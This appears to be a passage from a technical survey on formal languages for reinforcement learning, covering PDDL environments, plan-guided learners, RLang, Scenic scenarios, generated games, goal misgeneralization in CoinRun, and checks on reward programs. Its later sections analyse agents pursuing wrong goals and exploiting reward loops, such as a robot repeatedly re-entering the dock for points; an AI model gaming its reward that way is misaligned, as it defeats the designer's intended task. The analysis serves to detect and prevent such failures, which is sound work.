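The simplest use of these languages in reinforcement learning is to generate the training environment. Many learning algorithms are written for environments that follow the interface of OpenAI Gym, a software library, in which the agent sends an action and gets back an observation, a reward and a signal for whether the run is over. *PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) presents a tool that turns PDDL files into such environments. The reward is 1 when the goal is true and 0 otherwise, so it is as sparse as the dock bonus.

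A PDDL action can have parameters that the agent does not choose. For example, `pick-up` has a parcel and a shelf as parameters, but the robot can only take parcels from the shelf where it is standing, so it only chooses the parcel. Silver and Chitnis therefore recommend that the user mark which parameters the agent controls. In their library, PDDLGym, an impossible action leaves the state unchanged by default. In 2020, PDDLGym came with 20 domains but did not support numerical variables or action costs.

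In *pyRDDLGym*, Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2022) did the same for RDDL, adding random events, simultaneous actions and partial observations. RDDL runs had a fixed length, so they extended the language with a block of conditions that end a run early, for example after a delivery or a crash. The language's "state invariants" are unsuitable for the walkway rule because pyRDDLGym treats a broken invariant as an error in the description, raises an exception and marks the run as unfit for learning.

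An agent that uses only the Gym interface gains nothing from the formal description, because it sees the same observations and rewards as it would in a simulator written in Python. The agent, or a program that assists it, has to read the description to benefit from it.

### Plans that guide a learner

In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan, et al. (2020) gave a symbolic model to a planner and used the resulting plan to direct a learner. Their first environment was a small office on a grid, where a robot fetches coffee and mail. The symbolic model has actions such as "get-coffee" and "deliver-coffee" but omits walls and distances. Each symbolic action has a sub-policy that learns the movements. "Deliver-coffee" and "deliver-mail" share a sub-policy, which ends when the robot reaches the office.

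If the task is to deliver coffee and mail, a planner might return "get coffee, get mail, deliver coffee, deliver mail". That order is wasteful if the robot starts next to the mail. Illanes and colleagues therefore relaxed the plan into a partial-order plan, which requires only that the robot get each item before delivering it. A high-level learner then chooses among the actions that the plan currently allows.

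They trained on four tasks in a row, with up to five million steps for each, and kept the sub-policies from one task to the next. These are the results for the last and hardest office task:

| Method | Training steps on this task | Length of route |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | About 10 steps above the optimum |
| Same sub-policies, no plan | At least 1,800,000 for similar quality | Eventually about 5 steps above |
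| Q-learning | 3,850,000 | Optimal |

The 70,000 steps do not include the sub-policies' training on the three earlier tasks. Q-learning had no earlier training, so the second row, where the plan reduced training about 26-fold, is the fairer comparison. The plan-guided robot's final routes were slightly longer because a plan, like the partial programs of ALisp and DTGolog, can exclude the best behavior.

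### Rewards from a goal or a plan

A symbolic goal can also supply the reward. In the same paper, Illanes and colleagues analyze which rewards make reaching the goal optimal. If every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting, and some policy is certain to reach the goal, the best policy reaches it with the lowest expected total penalty. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, again without discounting, the best policy is the one most likely to reach it.

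They also state that, with discounting, a reward of 1 at the goal leads to the fewest expected steps. This is true when outcomes are deterministic but can fail when they are random. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes one step half the time and 100 steps the other half. With γ = 0.9, the first has a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and the second about 0.50, so the agent prefers the second route even though it takes 50.5 steps on average.

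In the earlier *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues turned the plan itself into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the last step. For a partial-order plan, the machine needs a state for each set of steps the agent might have finished. The coffee-and-mail plan has four steps and so 16 subsets of steps, but only nine can occur, since each item is either waiting, in hand or delivered.

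The experiment compared ways of using the plan on new tasks, with sub-policies trained in advance. Agents that followed a fixed plan step by step got decent results almost at once but then stopped improving. Learners that used the plan only as a reward needed up to ten times as many training steps to match them. The reward machine contains the whole sequence, but its reward is still sparse because it comes only at the end. The best method used the partial-order plan both as a reward and as a limit on which sub-policies the agent could choose.

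Grześ and Kudenko proposed shaping from a plan in 2008 to address this. In one simple version, the potential of a state is the number of plan steps the agent has completed, so each new step earns an immediate reward. In their 2020 experiments, Illanes and colleagues added shaping to Q-learning and to the learner without a plan, but it had little effect. Restricting the agent's choices helped far more than shaping did in those environments.

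### When the model is wrong

A planner trusts its model completely, while a model that a person writes is likely to have gaps. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, describe a household robot that has to enter a locked room. The user's model has three faults:

- In the model, any key opens the door. In reality, only the red one does.
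- The model has no battery. The real robot has to recharge on the way.
- In the model, the door stays open behind the robot. In reality, it closes.

A robot that follows the plan picks up the nearest key, which is the wrong one. Even with the red key, it runs out of power. If its last sub-task is to be in the room with the door open, it may never succeed, however long it practices.

Guan and colleagues take much less information from the model. They use it to find landmarks, which are facts that should become true on the way to the goal, and the order in which these facts should become true. For example, "has a key" should come before "door open". For each landmark, the robot learns several different policies. One may take the nearest key and another the red one. The system then looks for a combination of policies that reaches the goal. This could also help with the handover problem, because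 some of the delivery robot's shelf policies would probably stop on the aisle side.

The method works even when the model has many errors, as long as the goal fact is true only in real goal states and at least one successful trajectory makes the facts true in the order of some symbolic plan. Guan and colleagues found that the method guided agents to the goal in three test environments. However, learning several policies for every landmark takes more work than learning one.

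The second environment of Illanes and colleagues is the Minecraft-like crafting game that Andreas and colleagues introduced. When the agent carries wood across a tool bench in this game, the wood turns into a plank, even if the agent needs the wood for something else. The symbolic model omits this effect, and as a result, a learner with a partial-order plan did no better than one without any plan.

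Their remedy is to keep checking whether the rest of the plan can still work. The conditions come from working backward from the goal. To find what must be true before an action, the algorithm takes what must be true after it, removes the facts that the action brings about, and adds the action's preconditions. For the delivery robot, this gives:

| Rest of the plan | What must be true now |
|---|---|
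| Put down | Carrying the parcel, robot at the dock |
| Drive to dock, put down | Carrying the parcel |
| Pick up, drive to dock, put down | Robot and parcel at the shelf, gripper empty |
| Drive to shelf, pick up, drive to dock, put down | Parcel at the shelf, gripper empty |

The robot follows the shortest remainder of the plan whose conditions hold. If someone hands it the parcel, it skips the trip to the shelf. If the parcel falls on the floor, no remainder applies, so the robot needs a new plan. A behavior tree reacts to changes in a similar way, but its designer has to write the conditions by hand.

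With this monitoring, the partial-order learner did much better in the crafting game, though it still did not find high-quality policies. Monitoring also relies on accurate readings of the symbolic facts. *Learning to Recover from Plan Execution Errors during Robot Manipulation* (2024) notes that such systems are brittle when they extract those facts from imperfect sensor data.

Other methods learn what the model lacks. In *Learning Skills to Patch Plans Based on Inaccurate Models* (2020), the robot follows its plan where the model is reliable and switches to a learned skill where the model fails. *SPOTTER* (2020) searches backward from the goal to work out what a missing action would have to accomplish, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for it. The planner can then use the new action.

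Another way to limit the damage from a wrong plan is to use it only for potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if the potential is wrong. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), this guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training, so a designer could correct the plan along the way.

Language models can also write symbolic models, but they introduce errors. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025) asked GPT-4o to simplify detailed PDDL domains, for example by merging "enter username" and "enter password" into "log in". GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop irrelevant parameters, but it made more when it had to merge sequences of actions or alternative actions.

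### RLang and partial knowledge

PDDL has no way to say "I don't know". If a fact is missing from the starting list, it is false, and if an effect is missing, nothing changes. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023), in *RLang*, designed a language for people who know only part of the answer. An RLang program can describe any element of a decision process, including state features, goals, transitions, rewards, sub-policies and forbidden actions. For the delivery robot, it might contain:

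```
Proposition at_shelf := position in shelf_locations

ActionRestriction stay_off_walkway:
    if (position + [0, 1]) in walkway:
        Restrict up

Effect main:
    if at_shelf and A == pick_up:
        carrying' -> 1
    Reward -0.1
```

The restriction forbids moving up when the square above is in the walkway, and similar lines would cover the other directions. The effect gives the predicted result of picking up and sets a small penalty for every step. The program doesn't specify how the robot moves, so a learning algorithm that queries this gets a special "unknown" value, and the agent has to learn it for itself.

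Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compared agents that received such programs with agents that received nothing:

- In a crafting game, the program defined seven sub-tasks, three of them completely and four with only their start and end conditions. The informed agent learned the task and the uninformed one did not.
- In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, a rough hand-written policy shared control with the learned one and gradually gave way to it. The informed agent clearly did better.
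- In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the program was a single rule to push in the direction of travel. It scored −119 on average without any learning, against −110 for a solved task.
- In a grid with lava pits, the program described movement, walls and rewards. The agent computed its first value estimates from this model and earned high returns early in training.

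These results show that the knowledge was useful, but not that RLang is a better way to supply it than ordinary code, because none of the other agents had the same information. RLang's main advantage is that different algorithms can read the same program.

The lava program also wrongly assumed that every move would succeed, when a third of them failed. This did little harm because the agent used the model only for its initial estimates, which it then corrected from experience. A wrong action restriction would be harder to overcome, for the same reason that a wrong mask in a behavior tree is.

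Every RLang expression refers to a single step, which consists of a state, an action and the next state. RLang therefore cannot directly express a goal that depends on history, such as visiting a shelf before the dock, unless the state already records that history.

### Games that people invent

Most of the tasks so far come from researchers, who tend to choose ones that their languages can express. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) instead asked each participant to invent a single-player game with a scoring system, set in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. They then translated the resulting 98 games into a formal language by hand.

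They first tried PDDL and departed from it whenever a game contained something that PDDL could not express. A program in the resulting language has two required sections. The preferences describe what the player should do, and the scoring section turns the number of successes into points. Optional sections describe how to set up the room and when the game ends. In slightly simplified form, a game of throwing balls into a bin looks like this:

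```
(preference throw-in-bin
  (exists (?b - ball ?h - bin)
    (then
      (once (agent_holds ?b))
      (hold (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b)))
      (once (and (not (in_motion ?b)) (in ?h ?b))))))

(:scoring (* 5 (count throw-in-bin)))
```

"Once" requires a condition to be true in one state, "hold" requires it to be true throughout a sequence of states, and "then" orders the parts. The player has to hold a ball, throw it and have it come to rest in the bin, and each success earns five points. A goal that tested only the final state would also reward a player who walked over and dropped the ball in. SPECTRL could describe one throw but not an unlimited number of them. Unlike someone who writes a reward sketch, the player has already chosen the point values.

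To see how much the games had in common, Davidson and colleagues counted the time-related expressions in them, ignoring which objects they mentioned. They found 126 different structures. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, and the three most common are enough to build the throwing game above. But 63 of the 126 appeared only once, together making up about 12% of uses.

A fixed menu of task templates would therefore cover much of what people do but miss many of their ideas. To express their goals, people need a language with a small core of reusable parts that they can combine freely, and it must cover order in time, physical relations between objects, counting and arithmetic. The evidence is limited, partly because the instructions required a score, which guaranteed that scoring would be important. The researchers also revised the language as they translated the games and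 left out six unclear games and two very complex ones, so its fit to the 98 games is not an independent test. They acknowledge that a goal like "do well in school" has no obvious translation.

### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that invents games. It uses a measure called fitness to score how human-like a game is. Fitness is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the size of the game's program, whether the program contains redundant conditions, and whether any player in the recorded sessions ever satisfied its conditions. They trained the weights so that real games score higher than damaged ones. They made 1,024 damaged versions of each real game, each time deleting a random part of its program and generating a random replacement.

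The MAP-Elites search algorithm then looks for games that are both fit and varied. It keeps an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different mix of activities, such as two kinds of throwing and one kind of stacking. At every step, it changes a random game from the archive or crosses it with another. The new game enters the archive if its cell is empty or holds a less fit game. The 98 human games fall into only 47 of the 2,000 cells.

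One hundred people rated 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same cells and 30 generated games from cells with no human example, without knowing which were which. They rated seven qualities on a five-point scale. The human games and the generated games from the same cells did not differ significantly on any quality. Raters found the games from the other cells less human-like, less fun to play and harder to understand. One of these combined two largely unrelated activities, throwing a golf ball and placing blocks.

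The raters did not agree closely, so the study could have missed small differences. Davidson and colleagues also dropped the ten least fit games from the unfamiliar cells before the analysis, which probably made that group look better. Raters found fitter games more fun and more human-like but less creative, which suggests that the fitness measure favors typical games.

An interpreter turned these programs into state machines similar to reward machines and ran them on 382 recordings of people in the room, skipping a few rare predicates. This shows that software can use the programs to score real behavior. Davidson and colleagues trained no agents on the programs and leave that to future work, so it remains unknown whether a learner could master the games. The throwing game, for example, has a sparse reward, because the player scores nothing until a ball comes to rest in the bin.

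## Languages that describe distributions of training environments

A correct reward does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended task, because the agent learns from the environments it trains in. Suppose the delivery robot trains on a thousand warehouse floors that all have the dock in the middle of the east wall. "Take the parcel to the dock" and "take the parcel to the middle of the east wall" then earn the same reward on every run, so the robot could learn either goal. To separate the two, the designer has to vary the dock's position, and several languages exist for describing such variation.

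### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

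Success rates can hide the failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin on 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent included to measure accidental hits got it on 55.50%. Langosco and colleagues also tested agents on levels where they could walk through the end wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going, which suggests it had learned to move right rather than to find the wall.

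When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents ignored the coin much less often, and more random levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to pursue them wherever they appeared. A maze task, in which the agent had to find cheese that was always near one corner, needed more variation. The agent kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

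Sometimes the training levels leave the intended goal ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake if the designer cared about shape, but the agent could not have learned from the training levels whether shape or color mattered.

### Scenario programs in Scenic

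Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a language for scenario programs, which define distributions over environments, and first used it to generate images for training car detectors. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language with special syntax for arranging objects in space. An extended version, which *Scenic* (2020) describes, also covers how objects behave over time. A program for the delivery robot might look like this:

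```
behavior Cross(speed):
    try:
        do WalkTo(far_door, speed)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 2:
        do StandStill() for 3 seconds

ego = Robot on floor
dock = Dock on any_wall
shelf_A = Shelf on floor, with stocked Discrete({True: 7, False: 3})
shelf_B = Shelf on floor, with stocked Discrete({True: 7, False: 3})
Pallet ahead of shelf_A by Range(0.5, 3)
Person on walkway, with behavior Cross(Range(0.5, 1.5))

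require shelf_A.stocked or shelf_B.stocked
require (distance from shelf_A to dock) > 10
require[0.3] (distance from shelf_B to dock) < 5
```

A separate library defines the objects and regions for a particular simulator. The scenario takes the point of view of the `ego` object, here the robot. The phrase `on floor` picks a random point on the floor, and each shelf has a parcel with probability 0.7. The pallet's position is given relative to shelf A, so the user doesn't have to calculate coordinates, and Scenic automatically places the shelf first.

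The `behavior` block describes a person who crosses the walkway at a random speed. If the robot comes within two meters, the person stands still for three seconds and then continues.

The first two "require" lines are hard requirements, and Scenic discards any scene that breaks one. It also discards scenes in which objects overlap or stick out of the workspace. By default, the original language also requires every object to be visible from the ego object. The warehouse library would have to turn this default off, or the robot would never have to look for a shelf.

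The last line is a soft requirement, which should hold in at least 30% of scenes. Scenic enforces it as a hard requirement with probability 0.3 and ignores it otherwise. To guarantee the 30% minimum, the sampler has to make this choice once per scene and keep it through all retries. Suppose shelf B is near the dock in 10% of draws before the requirement is applied. If the choice stays fixed, the shelf is near the dock in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37% of scenes. If the sampler chose again after every discarded draw, this would fall to 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 14%.

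A Scenic program cannot branch on a random value, so the user can't write "if shelf A is stocked, add a second pallet". Fremont and colleagues accepted this restriction because it makes sampling more efficient.

### What a requirement costs

Scenic finds valid scenes by rejection sampling, which means drawing scenes until one meets all the requirements. If a fraction p of draws meets them, each valid scene takes 1/p draws on average. When 2% of draws meet the requirements, that is 50 draws per scene, or 50 million for a million training scenes, and about one scene in 20 would need more than 148 draws. Two independent requirements that are each met by 2% of draws would need an average of 2,500 draws per scene. The sampler would run forever if no scene could meet the requirements.

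Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. That is fast enough to generate a few thousand images, but reinforcement learning can need far more scenes. At two seconds each, a million scenes would take one processor 23 days.

Scenic reduces the number of draws needed by ruling out some positions in advance. For example, if a pallet's edges are all at least half a meter from its center, the center cannot be within half a meter of a wall. This pruning reduced the number of draws by a factor of three or more in some scenarios. The user can often avoid more draws by building a relation into the placement. Placing the pallet "ahead of shelf_A" wastes few draws, whereas placing it anywhere on the floor and then requiring it to be in front of the shelf wastes most of them.

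### Soccer scenarios for reinforcement learning

In *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Azad, Kim and colleagues (2021) connected Scenic to the soccer simulator Google Research Football. Their programs define where the players start, how the players outside the agent's control behave, what earns a reward and when a run ends. They published 32 scenarios and tested whether trained agents could handle changed starting positions.

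In one of the simulator's own exercises, a player must pass and shoot from fixed positions on the left side of the field. Agents trained on it reached an average goal difference of about 0.6, where 1 means scoring on every run. When Azad and colleagues moved the players to the matching positions on the right, the agents failed. Performance also dropped noticeably in most other attacking scenarios, but less in the defensive ones. Azad and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller in defense because those scenarios had more varied starting positions. Attack and defense differ in other ways too, so the CoinRun experiments, which varied only the coin's position, are stronger evidence that variation helps.

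The programs also revealed a weakness in an agent that won full games by an average of 6.99 goals. Azad and colleagues wrote a scenario in which two teammates stand unmarked near the opponents' goal. They had to program the teammates' behavior because the simulator's built-in players ran toward the ball instead of waiting. The agent rarely took advantage of the open players, and its average goal difference was 0.1. After five million more training steps on a mirror image of the scenario, its average on the original rose to 0.67. The two versions had different starting positions, so the agent had not just memorized them.

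### Languages that describe whole games

Scenic relies on a simulator for the basic rules of the world, whereas a game description language defines the rules as well. One such language, VGDL, the Video Game Description Language, describes two-dimensional arcade games. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018), each game has two files. The first lists the objects, what happens when they touch, when the game ends, and which character represents each object on the map. For the delivery robot, two of the rules might be:

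```
robot wall    > stepBack
robot walkway > killSprite
```

The second file is a map made of these characters, here with `r` for the robot, `=` for the walkway and `D` for the dock:

```
wwwwwwwwwww
wA...==...w
w....==..Dw
wB.r......w
wwwwwwwwwww
```

A program can generate new VGDL levels by rearranging text characters, and new games by changing the rules. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that the VGDL framework had more than 160 games and a connection to OpenAI Gym at the time.

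*Ludii* (Piette, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) did something similar for games such as chess and Go. The system builds each game from ludemes, familiar concepts such as "board", "piece" and "line". A description lists the equipment, then the rules for setting up, taking turns and ending the game. Replacing one ludeme gives a variant, such as a game won with four pieces in a row instead of five. *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions* (2021) reports that Ludii contained over 750 games built from 547 ludemes.

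### Generated rules and goals

People write most VGDL and Ludii games, but a program can also generate the goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduces XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates both the landscape and each player's goal. A goal combines predicates such as "near", "on", "see" and "hold" with "and", "or" and "not". For example, one player might have to get a purple cube onto the orange floor while another tries to put it on the gray floor. Each player earns 1 point for every step on which its goal is true.

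With about 200 predicates and up to three options of three predicates each, XLand's simple grammar gives more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A nine-by-nine map can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. But an XLand goal depends only on the current state, so it cannot require events to happen in a certain order.

After five rounds of training, the final agent was tested on 11,746 tasks, including some in games it had not seen in training. It scored on 95% of the tasks, including every one on which humans could score. This is a low bar, since one successful step out of 900 counts as scoring. But on about nine tasks in ten, the agent also reached at least 82% of a reference score based on the best agents trained so far.

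*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is a faster, grid-based version of XLand in which the rules of the world also change from task to task. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent must then put next to a green circle. If it puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes impossible until the next attempt. In the paper's main experiments, the agent did not see the rules or the goal, so it had to discover them over repeated attempts.

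Nikulin and colleagues generate each task with a program that picks a goal and then works backward, adding rules that produce the objects needed. The program also adds misleading rules that use up these objects. Their published benchmarks contain up to three million sets of rules. On the most varied benchmark, a standard learner still performed well below the optimum after a trillion steps. In a separate test, performance was much worse on types of goals left out of training.

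### Choosing the distribution

XLand filters its training tasks because the simplest choice, drawing every environment from one fixed distribution, wastes training on tasks that are already easy or still impossible. Before the agent trains on a task, the agent and a random policy each play it ten times. The system accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores high but usually does better than the random policy, and the random policy scores low. The thresholds change during training. Agents trained with this filter and a reward for exploration scored on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, and they did significantly worse without the filter.

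A curriculum based on difficulty can fail to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to drive to the east wall regardless of where the dock is. Training on floors where the dock is not on the east wall could correct this mistake, but the robot would do no better than a random policy on those floors, so a filter like XLand's would reject them as too hard.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when training can leave such a mistake uncorrected. Suppose each run's return lies between 0 and 1, and the dock is away from the east wall on 1% of training floors. A robot that always drives to the east wall then has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this robot. In a warehouse where the dock is always elsewhere,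 the same robot would always fail.

The result shows only that the error can persist. In the CoinRun experiment with 2% random levels, ignoring the coin probably reduced an agent's average reward by only about 1%, since it would still hit many coins by accident. Training still largely corrected the error.

Another approach is to search for environments where the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure this by regret, which is the best possible return in an environment minus the agent's own return. If the best robot would average 0.95 on a floor with its dock on the north wall and the current robot gets 0, the regret is 0.95. The search picks that floor over one with a sealed-off dock, where every robot gets 0 and the regret is therefore 0. A search for the lowest return could keep choosing the sealed floor, which is impossible and teaches the robot nothing.

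If the agent can see the whole layout and its regret is at most 0.01 in every environment, its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible under any distribution of those environments. Existing methods only approximate this. In grid experiments, agents trained by regret-based search pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on a fixed distribution, but still did so sometimes.

A person can also direct the search. Fremont and colleagues started from a picture of one car that their detector had mistaken for three. They wrote Scenic programs that varied one or two features at a time and found that the car's closeness to the camera was an important cause. Replacing 10% of the training images with other close-up views raised precision, the share of detections that were correct, from 82.9% to 87.4%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original picture instead lowered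 it to 78.7%, probably because the network fitted that one example too closely.

### Environments written by language models

Language models can now also write the environments. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, in which a language model proposes increasingly difficult training environments. Robots trained in them learned parkour skills that carried over to a real robot. In *Octax* (2025), a language model writes arcade games for CHIP-8, an old and simple game platform. Agents learned more slowly and scored lower on games meant to be harder, so the model had produced a usable range of difficulty.

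Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, put a description language between the idea and the code. Their system expands a theme into a written description and converts it into a structured file that specifies the rules, what the agent can observe, how observations look and how to generate levels. Coding agents then implement the file. An environment costs $4.12 on average. Zhang and colleagues generated environments from 100 themes and checked them in three ways:

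- A simple agent tried each environment, and the system removed any that crashed or froze.
- A validator checked whether the generated levels had reachable goals and sensible rewards.
- Two language models of different strength played each environment. If the weaker one consistently scored higher, the system discarded the environment because its reward probably did not measure skill.

Sixty-five environments passed, and Zhang and colleagues kept 36 of them for a benchmark. The checks might miss a reward that measures the wrong skill. If a delivery environment rewarded reaching the dock without a parcel, the stronger model might find the shortcut sooner and score higher, which would satisfy the third check.

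Errors in the rules are also hard to see. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), which uses coding agents to write faster versions of existing environments, warns that small errors in game mechanics or physics can accumulate over thousands of steps and corrupt training. Those versions can be checked against the originals, but a newly invented game has no original. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) have language models write each game as a single JavaScript file that people can play and agents can train on. By playing the game, the designer may notice faulty rules before training starts.

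### Events the author did not imagine

CoinRun's generated levels had different obstacles and widely varying difficulty, but the coin was always at the far right. One line in a scenario language could have varied its position, but someone would have had to think of writing it. The delivery robot's program has the same limitation. It varies the shelves, the dock, the pallet and the person, but it will never produce a wet floor, a second robot or a split parcel.

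Random noise and automatic search don't remove this limit. Scenic's `mutate` command shifts and turns objects that are already in the scene, and a search for high-regret environments covers only those the description allows. A language model might suggest the wet floor, but the simulator must also be able to model wheels slipping on water.

The reward must also be correct in the unusual environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in such cases. They also point out that a different approach may be necessary if none of the environments available before deployment separates the intended goal from the wrong one. The agent could, for example, detect that a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do.

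## What can be checked when a reward is a program

Training is an expensive way to find a mistake in a reward, because the mistake shows up only after the agent has learned to exploit it. A designer would want to answer three questions beforehand:

- Can an agent keep collecting reward by going round in a loop?
- Does every run with a high score complete the task?
- Do two versions of the reward agree, so that one can replace the other?

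Software can answer all three questions when the environment and the reward's memory are both finite. If the reward is arbitrary code, no single method works in every case.

### A profitable loop

Suppose the delivery robot's warehouse has three squares in a row: shelf, aisle and dock. The robot starts at the shelf. Every action gives a reward of -1, and the robot receives 10 each time a sensor detects the parcel arriving at the dock. A run ends when the robot puts the parcel down there, or after 25 steps.

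The reward has to remember whether the parcel was at the dock one step earlier, so its reward machine has two states, "away" and "at dock". The combined graph has a vertex for each possible pair of warehouse state and machine state, and an edge for each action. These are the edges that matter:

| From | Action | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf, empty, "away" | Pick up | Shelf, carrying, "away" | −1 |
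| Shelf, carrying, "away" | Drive | Aisle, carrying, "away" | −1 |
| Aisle, carrying, "away" | Drive | Dock, carrying, "at dock" | +9 |
| Dock, carrying, "at dock" | Drive back | Aisle, carrying, "away" | −1 |
| Dock, carrying, "at dock" | Put down | Delivered | −1 |

The robot can drive out of the dock and back in for 9 − 1 = 8 points a round. A program can find such loops by negating every reward and running the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for detecting cycles with a negative total. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive in this case. With γ = 0.95 and no time limit, a robot starting in the aisle gets 82.6 for driving in and out forever, compared with 8.05 for delivering at once.

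On a floor with 400 squares, the robot can be on any square and the parcel can be on any square or in the gripper, which gives 400 × 401 = 160,400 warehouse states. A graph of that size is easy to search. With ten parcels there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ states, so a finite graph can still be far too large to search.

When outcomes are random, the agent may be unable to stay on a cycle, so the structure to look for is an end component, a set of states in which the agent can remain forever by choosing suitable actions. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (2017) uses end components with positive reward to determine whether the maximum expected reward is finite. The maximum can be finite even when there is a harmful loop. If the robot had a 5% chance of breaking down for good on each trip out of the dock, it would eventually break down, but only after an average of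 19 extra arrivals.

### Completion and agreement

A program can check whether high scores imply completion by working backward through the graph from step 25 to find the best total for runs that deliver and for runs that don't. Going straight to the dock and putting the parcel down scores 6. The best run that delivers scores 86, because it drives in and out 10 more times before delivering. The best run overall scores 95 and never puts the parcel down.

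One fix is to subtract 10 points whenever the parcel leaves the dock. A round trip then loses 2 points overall. A run that never delivers the parcel lasts 25 steps and keeps at most one reward of 10, so it scores at most −15. Any run that scores higher must have delivered it.

*ViStep-RL* (2026) proves a similar threshold for agents that work with images. Its tasks are graphs of sub-goals, each with its own check, and the reward is the change in a progress score between 0 and 1, minus a charge for each error. Only a complete run without errors earns 1, and an incomplete run earns at most 1 − α, where α is the weight of the final answer. It follows that

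P(complete) ≥ 1 − (1 − E[R]) / α

where E[R] is the average return. With five equally weighted sub-goals, α is 0.2, so an average return of 0.95 guarantees that at least 75% of runs are complete. The ranking isn't perfect, because a complete run with two errors scores 0.6, while an incomplete one can score 0.8.

The paper also shows why the reward should be based on changes in progress. If the reward at every step were the current score, an agent could finish everything except the answer on the first step and then wait. Over ten steps it would receive a total reward of 8, compared with 5.5 for an agent that progressed steadily and finished.

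Suppose a reward F(x, y) depends only on the progress score before and after a step, and adds up to zero around every loop. *ViStep-RL* proves that it must be a difference, h(y) − h(x). Define h(x) as F(0, x). The loop 0 → x → 0 shows that F(x, 0) = −h(x), and the loop 0 → x → y → 0 then gives

h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0

This condition is stricter than safety requires, since a reward that loses points on every loop is also safe.

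A program can use the same idea to check whether two rewards agree. It starts with 0 at the first vertex, adds the difference between the two rewards along each edge, and checks that every path to a vertex gives the same number. For the repaired delivery reward and one that gives 10 only when the robot puts the parcel down at the dock, that number is 10 when the robot is holding the parcel at the dock and 0 otherwise. The two rewards therefore give equal totals to every run that ends in a delivery. The totals differ by 10 if time runs out while the robot is holding the parcel at the dock, another case of a final state with nonzero potential.

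### Rice's theorem

A reward written in Python need not have a finite graph. It can store the whole trajectory, count without limit and call other programs. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Rice (1953) stated the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for classes of sets whose members a program can list.

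"This reward can be collected without limit" is such a property. In the following function, P is any program, and `halts_within` runs it for at most n steps:

```
def total_reward(trajectory):
    n = len(trajectory)
    if halts_within(P, n):
        return 10 * arrivals(trajectory)
    return 10 * min(arrivals(trajectory), 1)
```

If P never stops, the function rewards at most one arrival. If P stops after a million steps, the function rewards every arrival in any longer run, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by driving in and out. A perfect loop checker would therefore determine whether P ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

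### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns all programs, not the particular one a designer has written. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) correctly makes this point about the theorem in general. It can be easy to prove that a ten-line reward program gives its reward only once. But each new program may need a new proof, which is a burden when a language model keeps rewriting the reward, as in InterEvolve.

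*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build AI systems from parts and operations with proven properties, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. A restricted reward language applies the same strategy to rewards.

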